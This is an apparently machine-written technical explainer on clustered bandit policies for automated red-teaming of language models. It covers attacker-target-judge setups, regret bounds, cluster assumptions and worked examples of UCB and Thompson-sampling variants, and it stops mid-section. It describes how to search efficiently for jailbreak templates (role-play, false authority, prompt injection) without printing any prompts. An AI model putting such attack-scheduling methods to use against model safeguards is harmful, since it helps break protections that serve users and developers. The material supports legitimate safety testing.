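# Clustered bandit policies for automated red-teaming: grouping attacks that share a success rate

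## Choosing the next attack with a limited number of attempts

Automated red-teaming uses software to search an AI model for failures before the public or a real attacker finds them. One program sends the model requests it ought to refuse, often wrapped in a role-play, a strange dialect or a false claim of authority, and a second program checks whether the model refused. Collections of such attacks keep growing, and every attempt costs money and takes computing time, so the attacking program needs a rule for choosing which attack to try next. One such rule, a clustered bandit policy, sorts the attacks into families and uses the result of one attack to update the estimates for others in its family, on the assumption that they succeed about equally often. How much this can save depends on how many attempts a policy needs when it learns about each attack separately.

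### Attacker, target and judge

In a red-teaming run, an attacker program supplies a prompt to the target, which is the model under test. A judge, which may be a person, a keyword rule or another language model, then scores the target's answer 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The attack success rate is the share of 1s among all scores.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack's measured success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates the chance of survival in a wider population. They also warn that studies use the term "success rate" for different quantities. Some studies take a single answer per harmful request, while others take hundreds and count the request as broken if any answer is harmful. The second figure rises with the number of attempts,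 even if the attack is no better. A prompt that works once in a hundred tries, for example, has a 0.98 probability of working at least once in 392 tries. Choosing the next attack requires the single-attempt figure, so an attack's success rate here means the probability that the judge counts one attempt with it as a success.

Judges make mistakes, and more attempts do not wash them out. Suppose a judge catches a fraction TPR of the true successes and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the failures. As Chouldechova and colleagues show, an attack with true rate α then has an expected measured rate of

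TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

With a judge that has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, attacks with true success rates of 0.30 and 0.10 have measured rates of 0.305 and 0.135. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.17. If the judge's error rates differ between attack methods, the order can change too. Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *RedTWIZ*, faced this problem while preparing for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a live competition. They rejected a judge that caught 98.8% of malicious code in testing because only 62.5% of its alarms were correct, and the false alarms would have misled their choice of attacks. They instead used a judge that missed a quarter of the malicious code but whose alarms were correct 88.2% of the time.

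### Red-teaming as a bandit problem

Choosing attacks by their results is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown odds and can find the good ones only by playing, which means spending coins on bad ones too. In red-teaming, an arm is one option that the attacker program can try: a single prompt, a template that can carry many different requests, or a whole style of attack. Each arm *a* has an initially unknown success rate μ_a. An attempt gives a reward of 1 with probability μ_a and 0 otherwise, called a Bernoulli reward. The budget, T, is the number of attempts available.

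A policy is a rule that picks the next arm from the results so far. Its usual score is its regret, the expected number of successes that it loses by not playing the best arm every time. With μ* for the highest success rate and N_a(T) for the number of attempts that go to arm *a*,

R(T) = Σ (μ* − μ_a) × E[N_a(T)],

where the sum runs over all the arms and E stands for the expected value. If the best template succeeds 30% of the time, each attempt on a template with a rate of 10% costs a fifth of a success. Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, write automated red-teaming in this form, with ten attack styles as the arms.

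The formulation assumes that an arm's rate stays fixed during the run and that one verdict does not affect the next. A template's rate is then an average over the requests the program inserts into it and over the randomness in the target's answers. The rate can change if a developer patches the target during the run. Regret is best suited to campaigns that seek many successes. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) instead treats red-teaming as an attempt to reach a first success within a fixed budget, which better suits an auditor who needs only one example of a failure.

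### Policies that learn about each attack separately

A flat policy ignores any grouping and keeps a separate record for every arm. The Upper Confidence Bound policy, or UCB, first tries each arm once. Before every later attempt *t* it computes for each arm the index

S/N + √(log t / 2N),

where S is the arm's number of successes so far, N its number of attempts and log the natural logarithm. It then plays the arm with the highest index. The first term is the observed success rate. The second is an allowance for uncertainty, large for an arm with few attempts and smaller as attempts accumulate, so that a promising arm with an unlucky start gets another chance.

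That allowance is wider than yes-or-no results require. A sharper one uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly such results tell two success rates apart. For rates p and q it is

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero if the rates are equal and grows as they move apart. The order of the rates matters, since D(0.10, 0.30) is about 0.116 and D(0.30, 0.10) is about 0.154. *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (Garivier and Cappé, 2011) uses this divergence to define KL-UCB, whose index is the highest rate q for which N × D(S/N, q) is at most log t. If a template has failed all 20 of its attempts by attempt 500 overall, its UCB index is 0.39 but its KL-UCB index is 0.27, so KL-UCB sets the template aside sooner.

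Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, relies on random draws in place of an allowance. For each arm it keeps a probability distribution over the values that the arm's success rate might have. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Johansson (2021), in *Thompson Sampling for Bandits with Clustered Arms*, give the steps for yes-or-no rewards:

1. Every arm starts with the distribution Beta(1, 1), under which all rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely.
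2. Before each attempt, the policy draws one random value from every arm's distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw.
3. A success adds one to the first number in that arm's Beta distribution, and a failure adds one to the second. The other arms keep theirs.

After one success in ten attempts, a template's success rate has the distribution Beta(2, 10). The mean is one sixth, but the spread is wide enough that the template's draw is still sometimes the highest. After ten successes in a hundred attempts, the distribution is Beta(11, 91), which is so narrow that a draw almost never reaches 0.30.

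There is some evidence that this works on language models as well as in simulations. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a test of 30 attacks on GPT-5.2, with no record of past success rates. Trying the attacks in random order broke the model on the first attempt for 5% of harmful requests. A version of Thompson sampling that learned from one request to the next succeeded on the first attempt for 40%.

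### The least that a flat policy can lose

In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a limit on how well any such policy can do. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, state it for yes-or-no rewards. As T grows, a policy must on average play each inferior arm *a* at least about

log T / D(μ_a, μ*)

times. The theorem covers every policy whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the success rates happen to be. Without that condition the claim would be false, because a policy that always plays arm 7 has no regret at all on the problems where arm 7 is the best.

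The limit exists because the policy has to rule out the possibility that a seemingly weak template is actually the best one. Suppose a template has a success rate of 0.10, and imagine a second world that is identical except that this template's rate is slightly above 0.30, making it the best arm. A policy that neglects the template does much worse than it could in the second world. To do well in both worlds, the policy must play the template often enough to tell them apart. Each attempt supplies about D(0.10, 0.30) = 0.116 units of evidence on average, on a logarithmic scale, and cutting the risk of error to roughly one in T takes log T units.

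Multiplying the number of attempts by the loss per attempt, and adding up over the inferior arms, gives the Lai-Robbins lower bound on regret:

R(T) ≳ log T × Σ (μ* − μ_a) / D(μ_a, μ*).

Garivier and Cappé proved that KL-UCB reaches this bound for yes-or-no rewards, and Kaufmann and colleagues proved the same for Thompson sampling, so no flat policy can improve on these two in the long run. UCB's guarantee is weaker because it replaces the divergence with twice the squared gap between the rates, which is never larger than the divergence.

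### One hundred templates in ten families

Suppose a team has 100 templates in ten families of ten. Templates in the best family have a success rate of 0.30, and those in the other nine have a rate of 0.10. A flat policy ignores the families, so it must reject the 90 inferior templates one at a time. It loses about 1.72 log T successes (0.20/0.116 ≈ 1.72) on each, or about 155 log T in total.

With a budget of 10,000 attempts, the bound is 1,425 lost successes out of the 3,000 that the best templates would have produced. This corresponds to 79 attempts on each of the 90 inferior templates, or more than 7,000 in all. The figure for UCB is 115 attempts per inferior template, which adds up to more than the whole budget. An imperfect judge raises the bound on attempts per inferior template, by nearly half with the measured rates of 0.305 and 0.135 from the example above.

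For 1,000 attempts, the same formula gives about 1,070 lost successes. This is impossible, because even the worst policy, which plays only inferior templates, loses 0.20 per attempt, or 200 in total. Choosing templates at random loses 180.

| Budget T | 155 log T | Loss from random choice | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,069 | 180 | 200 |
| 5,000 | 1,318 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,425 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
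| 100,000 | 1,782 | 18,000 | 20,000 |

The theorem correctly describes how regret grows as T goes to infinity, but it gives no guarantee for any particular budget. In this example, the formula exceeds the largest possible loss until T passes roughly 6,800.

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) describe what happens before then in *Explore First, Exploit Next*. Regret at first grows almost linearly, because the policy plays all arms about equally often. Differences between the arms then begin to show during a transition phase. Regret grows with log T only in the last phase, when the policy is confirming what it already has good reason to believe, and they note that applications with many arms may not reach this phase. In their simulation of Thompson sampling on six arms, with success rates from 0.005 to 0.05, actual regret stayed far below the supposed lower bound at every budget they plotted.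 Their version of the theorem also allows several arms to tie for best, as in the example here.

The bound can be a fair guide when there are few arms and the differences between their success rates are large. Garivier and Cappé simulated ten arms over 20,000 attempts, an average of 2,000 per arm. The best arm had a success rate of 0.10 and the others 0.05 or below, and the regret of KL-UCB was close to the bound. The team with 100 templates has an average of 100 attempts per arm at T = 10,000, and ten at T = 1,000.

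Red-teaming budgets are often smaller still. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* allows five attempts per harmful request, and Ziakas and colleagues report results for 10 and 20. A policy can carry its learning from one request to the next, so its estimates may draw on more attempts than these figures suggest, but the time and computation each attempt takes limit the total too. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), each run used three language models, as attacker, target and judge, and the runs in the main comparison took 10 to 12 hours. *AutoPI* (2026), which tests AI agents with prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads), had a more generous budget. On one benchmark it ran the target 11,401 times, averaging 378 runs on each scenario that it failed to break.

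With budgets of this size, a flat policy yields little information about any one template. If the team spreads 1,000 attempts evenly, each template gets ten. About six of the ten good templates will then show three or more successes, but so will about six of the 90 inferior ones, by chance. If the team shortlists templates with at least three successes, about half the shortlist will be inferior.

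Carlsson and colleagues use clusters because regret grows with the number of arms, and Gore and Chaporkar (2025) prove in *Clus-UCB* that the Lai-Robbins bound itself falls if a policy knows which arms have similar rates. In the example, grouping the templates into families turns the same 1,000 attempts into 100 per family, and the best family would have about 30 successes against about 10 for each of the others. Chance would rarely change any of these counts by more than ten, so the team could be almost certain which family to pursue, provided that the templates in a family do share a success rate.

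## What it means for attacks to share a success rate

In the example of 100 templates, every template in a family had exactly the same success rate. Bandit researchers have also studied looser versions of this assumption, usually for online shops, pricing or drug dosing. None of the definitions below comes from work on language models. In all of them, the policy is given the clusters at the start and has to learn only the arms' success rates. The definitions differ in how much a result with one template reveals about the others, and in what a red-teamer would have to know before the first attempt.

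### Equal rates

In the strictest version, every arm *a* in a cluster C has the same success rate, μ_a = μ_C. Three role-play templates might all have a rate of 0.30. If they succeed 4, 2 and 3 times in ten attempts each, the differences are noise, and the best estimate for all three is 9 out of 30. Pooling the counts cuts the standard error from about 0.14 to 0.08.

The three templates are effectively one arm when counting successes, so a policy gains nothing by choosing among them. Gore and Chaporkar's lower bound reflects this, since an inferior cluster whose arms all have the same rate adds no more to the bound than a single arm would.

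The red-teamer needs to know that the templates are interchangeable, but not what their common success rate is. This is still a strong assumption, because it is false for the whole family if the developer has trained the target to refuse one of the three templates.

### Known functions of one hidden parameter

Templates in a family may have different success rates that all depend on the same property of the target. *Regional Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Zhou and Shen, 2018) gives each group of arms one unknown parameter θ. Each arm *k* in the group has a known function μ_k, and its expected reward is μ_k(θ). In the paper's pricing example, the arms are prices, each group is a market, and θ describes the size of the market. Expected sales at price p are (1 − θp)², so a seller who observes sales at one price can work out θ and predict sales at every other price. The idea builds on *Global Bandits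 with Holder Continuity* (2014), where a single parameter governs all the arms. That paper sketches the extension to separate groups but leaves the formal derivation for later.

For a red-teaming version, suppose θ measures how readily a target believes false claims of authority, and three templates have success rates of θ, θ/2 and θ². If θ = 0.6, the rates are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.36. A red-teamer who gets 30 successes in 100 attempts with the second template can double that rate to estimate θ, then predict the other two rates without trying either template. The predictions are less precise than direct tests because doubling the rate also doubles its standard error, to about 0.09. Testing the first template 100 times would give a standard error of about 0.05.

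Wang, Zhou and Shen's model places two conditions on the functions. For any two parameter values θ and θ′, an arm's expected rewards must differ by at least D₁|θ − θ′|^γ₁ and at most D₂|θ − θ′|^γ₂, where D₁ and D₂ are positive constants, γ₁ > 1 and 0 < γ₂ ≤ 1. The lower limit ensures that every arm's results provide information about θ, which excludes a template that fails whatever the value of θ. The upper limit prevents a small error in θ from causing a large error in a predicted rate.

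Singh, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-armed bandits with dependent arms*, allow several parameters per cluster and drop the lower limit. Instead, they require that any parameter change detectable in one arm's results also be detectable in the results of every other arm in the cluster. A pair of yes-or-no arms with success rates θ and 1 − 2θ can meet the conditions of Wang and colleagues but fail these, so these conditions are not simply looser.

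In one simulation, each cluster holds two arms, with success rates θ and 1 − θ. If θ is 0.1, the rates are 0.1 and 0.9. The arms share a parameter but can have different rates, and a success with one is evidence that the other succeeds less often. Equal rates are the special case in which every arm's success rate is θ itself.

This version demands the most prior knowledge. The red-teamer would have to know, for example, that the second template works exactly half as often as the first, regardless of the target's value of θ. Tests on earlier models might suggest such a ratio, but it may not hold for a new target. Singh and colleagues leave to future research the development of algorithms that can handle wrongly specified functions.

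### Rates within a known width

A red-teamer may have no formula linking the templates but still be confident that their success rates are close. The width of a cluster is the difference between its highest and lowest success rates. Gore and Chaporkar give the policy a number β for each cluster and assume that the cluster's width is less than β. For example, a cluster of templates with rates of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26 has a width of 0.04, so it satisfies the assumption with β = 0.05. As β approaches 0, the model approaches the equal-rate model, and when β = 1, the grouping provides no information about the rates.

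A width limit is most useful for ruling out a family. Suppose many attempts have shown that one template has a success rate of 0.10. With β = 0.05, no other template in its family can reach 0.15. If a template outside the family has a rate of 0.30, the policy can drop the whole family without testing its other templates. If the best template outside the family has a rate of only 0.13, the policy has to test the family's other templates too, because one of them could have a higher rate.

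The red-teamer needs only an upper limit on the width. Setting it too high loses little more than some of the savings, but setting it too low can be much worse. If a family contains rates of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.60 and the policy uses a β of 0.05, it would wrongly rule out the third template after measuring the first. Gore and Chaporkar find that underestimating the width of an inferior cluster does no harm and can even reduce regret, but that underestimating the width of the best cluster may make regret grow in proportion to the number of attempts. Since the red-teamer does not know which family is best, it is safer to set a generous limit for all of them. The policy cannot learn the widths as it goes and still reach the best possible long-run regret, because the widths can be arbitrary.

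### Rates from a common distribution

*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Dependent Arms* (Pandey, Chakrabarti and Agarwal, 2007) describes dependence among arms with a generative model, in which each arm's success rate is drawn at random from its cluster's distribution. Two arms in a cluster tend to have similar rates if the distribution is narrow, but there need not be a fixed limit on how much their rates differ.

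Suppose experience suggests that half of attack families are strong and half are weak. Success rates in a strong family come from the distribution Beta(6, 14), which has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so three templates in the family could easily have rates of 0.42, 0.31 and 0.19. Rates in a weak family come from Beta(2, 18), which has a mean of 0.10. Before any attempt, the expected rate of every template is 0.20.

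If one template then succeeds in three of its first five attempts, the probability that its family is strong rises from 0.50 to 0.90 by Bayes' rule. The template's own expected success rate rises to 0.34, and that of an untried template in the same family rises to 0.28. The untried template's rate rises less because the five attempts are evidence about it only through what they show about the family. If the red-teamer already knew that the family was strong, the attempts would not change the expected rates of the other templates, because results carry over only while something about the family's distribution is uncertain.

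This is the weakest of the four versions because it need not rule out any combination of rates. A family with a low average success rate can contain one excellent template, though it rarely does. The red-teamer has to supply the shape of the distributions, which a team could estimate from its records if it has run the same families against several earlier models. Gore and Chaporkar treat their own model as the special case in which the rates are uniform over a limited range. They contrast it with the two-level policy of Pandey and colleagues, which they say relies on the rates lying close to the cluster's mean.

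### Ordering families by their rates

A red-teamer can also save attempts without assuming that the rates in a family are similar, if one family is better than the rest in a suitable sense. *Categorized Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2020) defines three such orderings, called dominance. For example, family A might have success rates of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25, and family B rates of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

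- **Group-sparse dominance.** Every rate in A is at or above a known threshold, with at least one strictly above it, and every rate in B is at or below it. The paper sets the threshold at zero for convenience, but success rates cannot be negative, so a red-teamer would need a positive one. Here 0.22 would do.
- **Strong dominance.** The lowest rate in A is at least as high as the highest rate in B, but the policy does not know where the boundary lies.
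- **First-order dominance.** For any rate x, the share of A's arms with rates at or below x is no larger than the share of B's. If the families are the same size, this means that the best template in A is at least as good as the best in B, the second best at least as good as the second best, and so on. Family A dominates a family with rates of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 in this sense, but not strongly, because 0.25 is less than 0.40.

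Group-sparse dominance implies strong dominance, and strong dominance implies first-order dominance. Under each assumption, one unknown family dominates all the others and so must contain the best template. The remaining families need not be ordered among themselves.

Carlsson and colleagues use a slightly stricter form of strong dominance. They measure the best cluster's separation from another by subtracting the other cluster's highest rate from the best cluster's lowest, and they require the result to be positive. For A and B, the separation is 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05. They note that other researchers call the same condition "tight clustering". That name is confusing because the condition doesn't limit the width of any cluster.

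Under strong dominance, a policy can reject a family by comparing any one of its templates with any template from another family. If the first template has a lower success rate, its family cannot be the best, although the policy needs enough attempts to make the comparison reliable. If the threshold is known, one template clearly below it is enough to rule out that template's family. Neither shortcut works under first-order dominance, because a good family may contain templates that are worse than some in a poor one. The policy has to compare the families' rates rank by rank instead.

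Dominance does not let a red-teamer predict one template's rate from another's. Someone who knows that A dominates B and has measured the 0.25 template still cannot tell whether A's best template has a rate of 0.26 or 0.90. Strong dominance also requires a different kind of prior knowledge. The red-teamer must believe that the worst template in the best family is better than every template outside it, but need not know which family is best. Carlsson and colleagues concede that this is often too much to expect in practice.

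### What click data from a shop show

Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet test the orderings on a month of data from Cdiscount, a large French online shop. The arms are products, and the success rate is the click-through rate, the share of displays that lead to a click. They list ten products in each of four categories, three among the shop's largest by revenue and one smaller.

| Category | Highest rate | Second highest | Lowest | Width |
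|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0133 | 0.0114 | 0.0080 | 0.0053 |
| 2 | 0.0140 | 0.0088 | 0.0074 | 0.0066 |
| 3 | 0.0089 | 0.0086 | 0.0041 | 0.0048 |
| 4 | 0.0069 | 0.0063 | 0.0038 | 0.0031 |

Categories 1 and 2 strongly dominate category 4, since even their least popular products attract more clicks than its most popular one. Category 2 dominates category 3 only in the first-order sense, because its least popular product has a lower click rate (0.0074) than category 3's most popular one (0.0089). Category 3 also dominates category 4 in the first-order sense. The rates within each category are far from equal. The best product has about 1.7 times the rate of the worst in category 1, and about 2.2 times in category 3.

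The top two categories cannot be compared under any of the three orderings. Category 2 has the best product overall, but category 1 is ahead at each of the other nine ranks. So no category dominates all the others, and the assumption fails on the data that Jedor and colleagues chose to illustrate it. They suggest that the top product in category 2 may be an outlier, and note that category 1 would have dominated if that product's rate had been 5% lower. They argue that assuming dominance would still give good results.

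For a shop this is a reasonable defence. A policy that settled on category 1 would lose at most 0.0007 clicks per display, and it takes about 220,000 displays of each product to tell a rate of 0.0140 from one of 0.0133 with reasonable confidence. The defence is weaker for red-teaming, where a single template that works far better than its relatives may be what the team is looking for. If the best product in category 2 had a rate of 0.10, the order of the other nine would not matter, and a policy that relied on the dominance of category 1 would miss that product.

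### Tight families can overlap and wide ones can dominate

If all the templates within each family have the same success rate, the family with the highest rate strongly dominates the others, at least under the definition that allows ties. In the example of 100 templates, every family has a width of zero, and the separation is 0.20.

Two clusters are not guaranteed to be ordered by dominance if either has a positive width. Gore and Chaporkar simulate one cluster with rates of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84 and another with rates of 0.81, 0.83 and 0.85. Both are narrow, but neither strongly dominates the other because their ranges overlap. The second still dominates in the first-order sense, but a small change in the rates can remove that too. For example, a family with rates of 0.31, 0.29 and 0.28 has a better best template than a family with three rates of 0.30, but its second and third templates are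 worse. These families have widths of only 0.03 and zero, yet they are not comparable under any of the orderings.

A family with success rates of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.35 strongly dominates one with rates of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, even though its own rates vary widely. The first family's width is 0.55, so measuring one of its templates well is little help in estimating the rates of the others. But its lowest rate is 0.05 above the second family's highest, so the separation is positive and a policy can still use the order of the two families.

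A family can also fail on both counts and still contain the best template. Another of Gore and Chaporkar's simulations has one cluster with rates of 0.67, 0.68 and 0.69 and another with rates of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. The best arm is in the second cluster, whose average is less than half that of the first. A policy that judges clusters by their averages would take a long time to find that arm.

### Similar wording, correlated outcomes and similar targets

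All of these definitions depend only on success rates, not on what an attack looks like. Two templates that differ by a single word may have rates of 0.40 and 0.02 if the word triggers a filter. A poem and a fake error log may both have a rate of 0.30, which would satisfy the equal-rate assumption. Grouping attacks by their wording therefore assumes that similar texts have similar success rates. Carlsson and colleagues simulate this situation by giving each arm a random number x, clustering the arms by x, and setting each arm's success rate to a function of x. The arms in a cluster then have similar rates only where the function does not change sharply.

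Templates with the same success rate may succeed on different requests. Suppose two templates each work on 30 out of 100 harmful requests. Using both breaks the target on 30 requests if they work on the same ones, and on 60 if they have none in common. The correlation between their outcomes is 1 in the first case and −0.43 in the second. Outcomes can also be correlated when rates differ. If one template works on 30 requests and another works on only ten of those, the correlation is 0.51. A red-teamer who wants to break the target on as many different requests as possible needs to know how much the templates' successes overlap, which can't be worked out from a shared success rate.

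Singh and colleagues similarly distinguish their model from older work on "side observations", in which playing one arm also reveals the actual rewards of its neighbours. They consider that assumption too restrictive. A shared parameter gives only indirect, noisy information about other arms. For example, a success with one template may raise the estimated success rate of another without showing that the other would have worked on the same request.

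"Clustered bandits" can also refer to groups of users, each of whom has a separate bandit problem. Pal, Suggala and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Algorithms for Latent Bandits with Cluster Structure*, study users in unknown groups, where each arm has the same expected reward for every user in a group. Yash, Ghosh and Karamchandani (2025), in *Near Optimal Best Arm Identification for Clustered Bandits*, also treat the groups as unknown and look for each user's best arm. In red-teaming, a target corresponds to a user.

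| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Target B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Target C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Targets A and B form a cluster in this second sense, although the three templates have very different success rates on each target. A red-teamer who has tested template 1 on target A can predict its success rate on target B, but learns nothing about template 2. On target C, the three templates share a success rate, so testing one improves the estimate for the other two.

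## Choosing a cluster first and then an attack within it

A red-teamer who has sorted templates into families can first choose a family for each attempt and then a template within it. Pandey and colleagues proposed this cluster-then-arm policy for web advertising, and other researchers have since adapted it to drug dosing, web servers and antennas. None of this work tested it on a language model, so the templates below are illustrations. The policies differ mainly in how they score a family, which is harder than scoring a template because a family's record depends on which of its templates the policy tried.

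### Scoring a family as if it were one arm

Pandey and colleagues build their two-level policy by applying an ordinary flat policy twice, first to choose a cluster, treating each cluster as one hypothetical arm, and then to choose an arm within it. Any flat policy works, as long as each cluster has an estimated success rate and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty. The same three researchers describe this method in detail in a patent application, *System and method for matching objects using a cluster-dependent multi-armed bandit* (Agarwal, Chakrabarti and Pandey, 2009).

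The estimate should reflect the best template in the family, since that is the one the policy will eventually play. The patent application describes three ways to compute it:

- **MEAN** divides the family's total successes by its total attempts.
- **MAX** takes the estimate for whichever template in the family currently looks best.
- **The distribution of the maximum** uses all the family's results to work out how high its best success rate is likely to be.

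MEAN is the simplest, but weak templates lower it. If a family has one template with a rate of 0.60 and nine with a rate of 0.10, and the policy tries them equally often, MEAN settles at 0.15. A family whose templates all have a rate of 0.20 then looks better. The problem gets worse as families grow.

MAX avoids this but ignores the evidence about the family in the other templates' results. It can also easily overrate a family by chance when each template has been tried only a few times. Suppose all ten templates in a family have a success rate of 0.10 and the policy has tried each five times. The probability that at least one of them has two or more successes is 0.57, and MAX would then score the family at 0.40 or higher.

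The distribution of the maximum gives the least biased estimate. It often has no formula, so the policy has to simulate it by repeatedly drawing a possible success rate for every template and noting the highest. Agarwal and colleagues describe it as the slowest of the three to compute.

They also derive an exact two-step policy for a different objective, in which the value of a success shrinks slightly, by a factor α, with each attempt. For each cluster, they suppose the policy can stop at any point and collect a lump sum. The cluster's index is the smallest sum that makes stopping at least as good as continuing with that cluster. The best policy picks the cluster with the highest index and plays the best arm for continuing with it.

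Nobody can compute this index exactly, because a cluster has an unlimited number of possible records. It can be approximated by looking only *k* attempts ahead, which multiplies the upper limit on the error by α^k. A budget of 1,000 attempts corresponds roughly to α = 0.999. Looking ten attempts ahead would then reduce the limit by only 1%, yet a cluster of ten templates allows about ten trillion sequences of choices and results over those ten attempts. For long runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the simpler policies built on MEAN, MAX or the distribution of the maximum.

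### A two-level index that includes past results

Bouneffouf, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Exploitation of Clustering and History Information in Multi-Armed Bandit*, use MEAN with a UCB index at both levels. Their algorithm, HUCBC, also accepts results from before the run. Let S and N be a template's successes and attempts in the current run, and S₀ and N₀ the same counts from earlier tests. Before attempt *t*, the template's index is

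(S + S₀)/(N + N₀) + √(2 log(t + N₀) / (N + N₀)).

A family's index uses the same formula with the family's totals. Each attempt then has three steps:

1. Compute the index of every family and choose the family with the highest.
2. Compute the index of every template in that family and play the template with the highest.
3. Add the result to the records of both the template and the family.

Without past results, N₀ is zero and the algorithm reduces to what Carlsson and colleagues call UCBC. The allowance for uncertainty is twice as wide as in the flat UCB index given earlier, so the policy explores more. The formula divides by the number of attempts, so a program has to try any family or template that has no record before it can compare indices.

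Past results change both parts of the index, the estimated rate and the allowance. Suppose a template has failed all five of its attempts by attempt 31. Its estimated rate is zero, so its index of 1.17 comes entirely from the allowance. If the same template had also succeeded in eight of 20 earlier tests, its estimated rate would rise to 0.32, but the allowance would shrink to 0.56 and the index would fall to 0.88. A good history can therefore make a policy less likely to try a template, because there is less left to learn about it.

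Bouneffouf and colleagues assume that old and new results come from the same distribution, which is doubtful if the earlier tests were on a previous version of the target. The developer may have trained the new version to refuse that template, and the index would still give each of the 20 old results as much weight as a new one. The same paper offers another algorithm, META, that hedges between using the clusters and ignoring them.

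### Thompson sampling at two levels

Carlsson and colleagues replace the two indices with random draws. Their algorithm, Thompson sampling with clustered arms or TSC, keeps a Beta distribution for each family as well as for each template:

1. Every family and every template starts with Beta(1, 1).
2. The policy draws one value from each family's distribution and chooses the family with the highest draw.
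3. It draws one value for each template in that family and plays the template with the highest draw.
4. It adds the result to the distributions of both the template and its family, in the same way as flat Thompson sampling does for a template alone.

TSC is a randomised form of MEAN, because the family's distribution includes every result from every member. Unlike the UCB versions, it needs no special rule for untried templates, because they start with a Beta(1, 1) distribution.

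The MAX counterpart is TSMax, which Zhao, Li and Poloczek (2019) developed in *Fast Reconfigurable Antenna State Selection with Hierarchical Thompson Sampling* to choose antenna settings. As Carlsson and colleagues describe it, TSMax uses the distribution of a family's best-performing arm so far to represent the family, rather than keeping a separate record for it. It then uses Thompson sampling again to choose an arm within the family. In the 2019 title, "hierarchical Thompson sampling" means TSMax, but Carlsson and colleagues use the phrase for a different algorithm that works on trees.

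Some judges grade an answer on a scale instead of passing or failing it. *Fast Online Learning with Gaussian Prior-Driven Hierarchical Unimodal Thompson Sampling* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of TSC for these scores that draws from normal distributions. After N attempts, the distribution for a template or family is centred on its average reward, with variance 1/(N + 1). For yes-or-no results, this version would waste attempts by trying weak families for longer than the Beta version, because its distributions are wider. For a family with four successes in 20 attempts, the standard deviation is 0.22 under the normal version and 0.09 under the Beta version.

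### One round by hand

Suppose a red-teamer has two families of two templates each, and has made 30 attempts so far.

| Template | Successes / attempts | Observed rate | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3/10 | 0.30 | Beta(4, 8) |
| A2 | 1/10 | 0.10 | Beta(2, 10) |
| B1 | 0/5 | 0.00 | Beta(1, 6) |
| B2 | 2/5 | 0.40 | Beta(3, 4) |

Family A has four successes in 20 attempts and family B has two in 10. Before attempt 31, the policies score the families as follows.

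| Method | Family A | Family B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEAN | 0.20 | 0.20 | Tie |
| MAX | 0.30 | 0.40 | B |
| UCBC | 0.79 | 1.03 | B |
| TSC | Draw from Beta(5, 17) | Draw from Beta(3, 9) | B with probability 0.54 |
| TSMax | Draw from Beta(4, 8) | Draw from Beta(3, 4) | B with probability 0.66 |

The families tie on MEAN, so UCBC chooses B, which has a larger allowance because it has had half as many attempts. Within B, the two templates have equal allowances, so the policy plays B2, which has the better record.

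TSC chooses B only slightly more often than A. The Beta distributions for A and B have means of 0.23 and 0.25. The observed success rates are equal, but B has the shorter record, so the Beta(1, 1) prior pulls its mean closer to one half. TSC plays B2 with probability 0.91 once it has chosen B, and A1 with probability 0.84 once it has chosen A. Over both steps, the probabilities are 0.49 for B2, 0.38 for A1, 0.07 for A2 and 0.05 for B1. TSMax chooses B more often than TSC does because it does not count B1's five failures against the family.

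Say the policy plays B2. The result changes the records of B2 and family B, while everything in family A stays as it was.

| | Before | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2's record | 2/5 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| MEAN for family B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| MAX for family B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| TSC's distribution for B | Beta(3, 9) | Beta(4, 9) | Beta(3, 10) |
| Probability that TSC chooses B next | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
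| TSMax's distribution for B | Beta(3, 4) | Beta(4, 4) | Beta(3, 5) |
| Probability that TSMax chooses B next | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.57 |

After a failure, MEAN favours A by 0.20 to 0.18, while MAX still favours B by 0.33 to 0.30. A success with B1 would have raised MEAN's score for B to 0.27 and given TSC the same Beta(4, 9) as a success with B2. MAX would have stayed at 0.40, because B1's record of one success in six attempts would still be worse than B2's. TSMax's estimate for the family would also have stayed the same.

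MAX and TSMax discard useful evidence when all the templates in a family have the same success rate, whereas MEAN and TSC count the other templates' failures against one that is much better. A red-teamer choosing between the two approaches therefore has to guess how widely the rates in a family vary.

### Why a family's record drifts

A family's success rate, unlike a single template's, depends on which of its templates the policy plays. It rises as the policy learns to avoid the weak ones.

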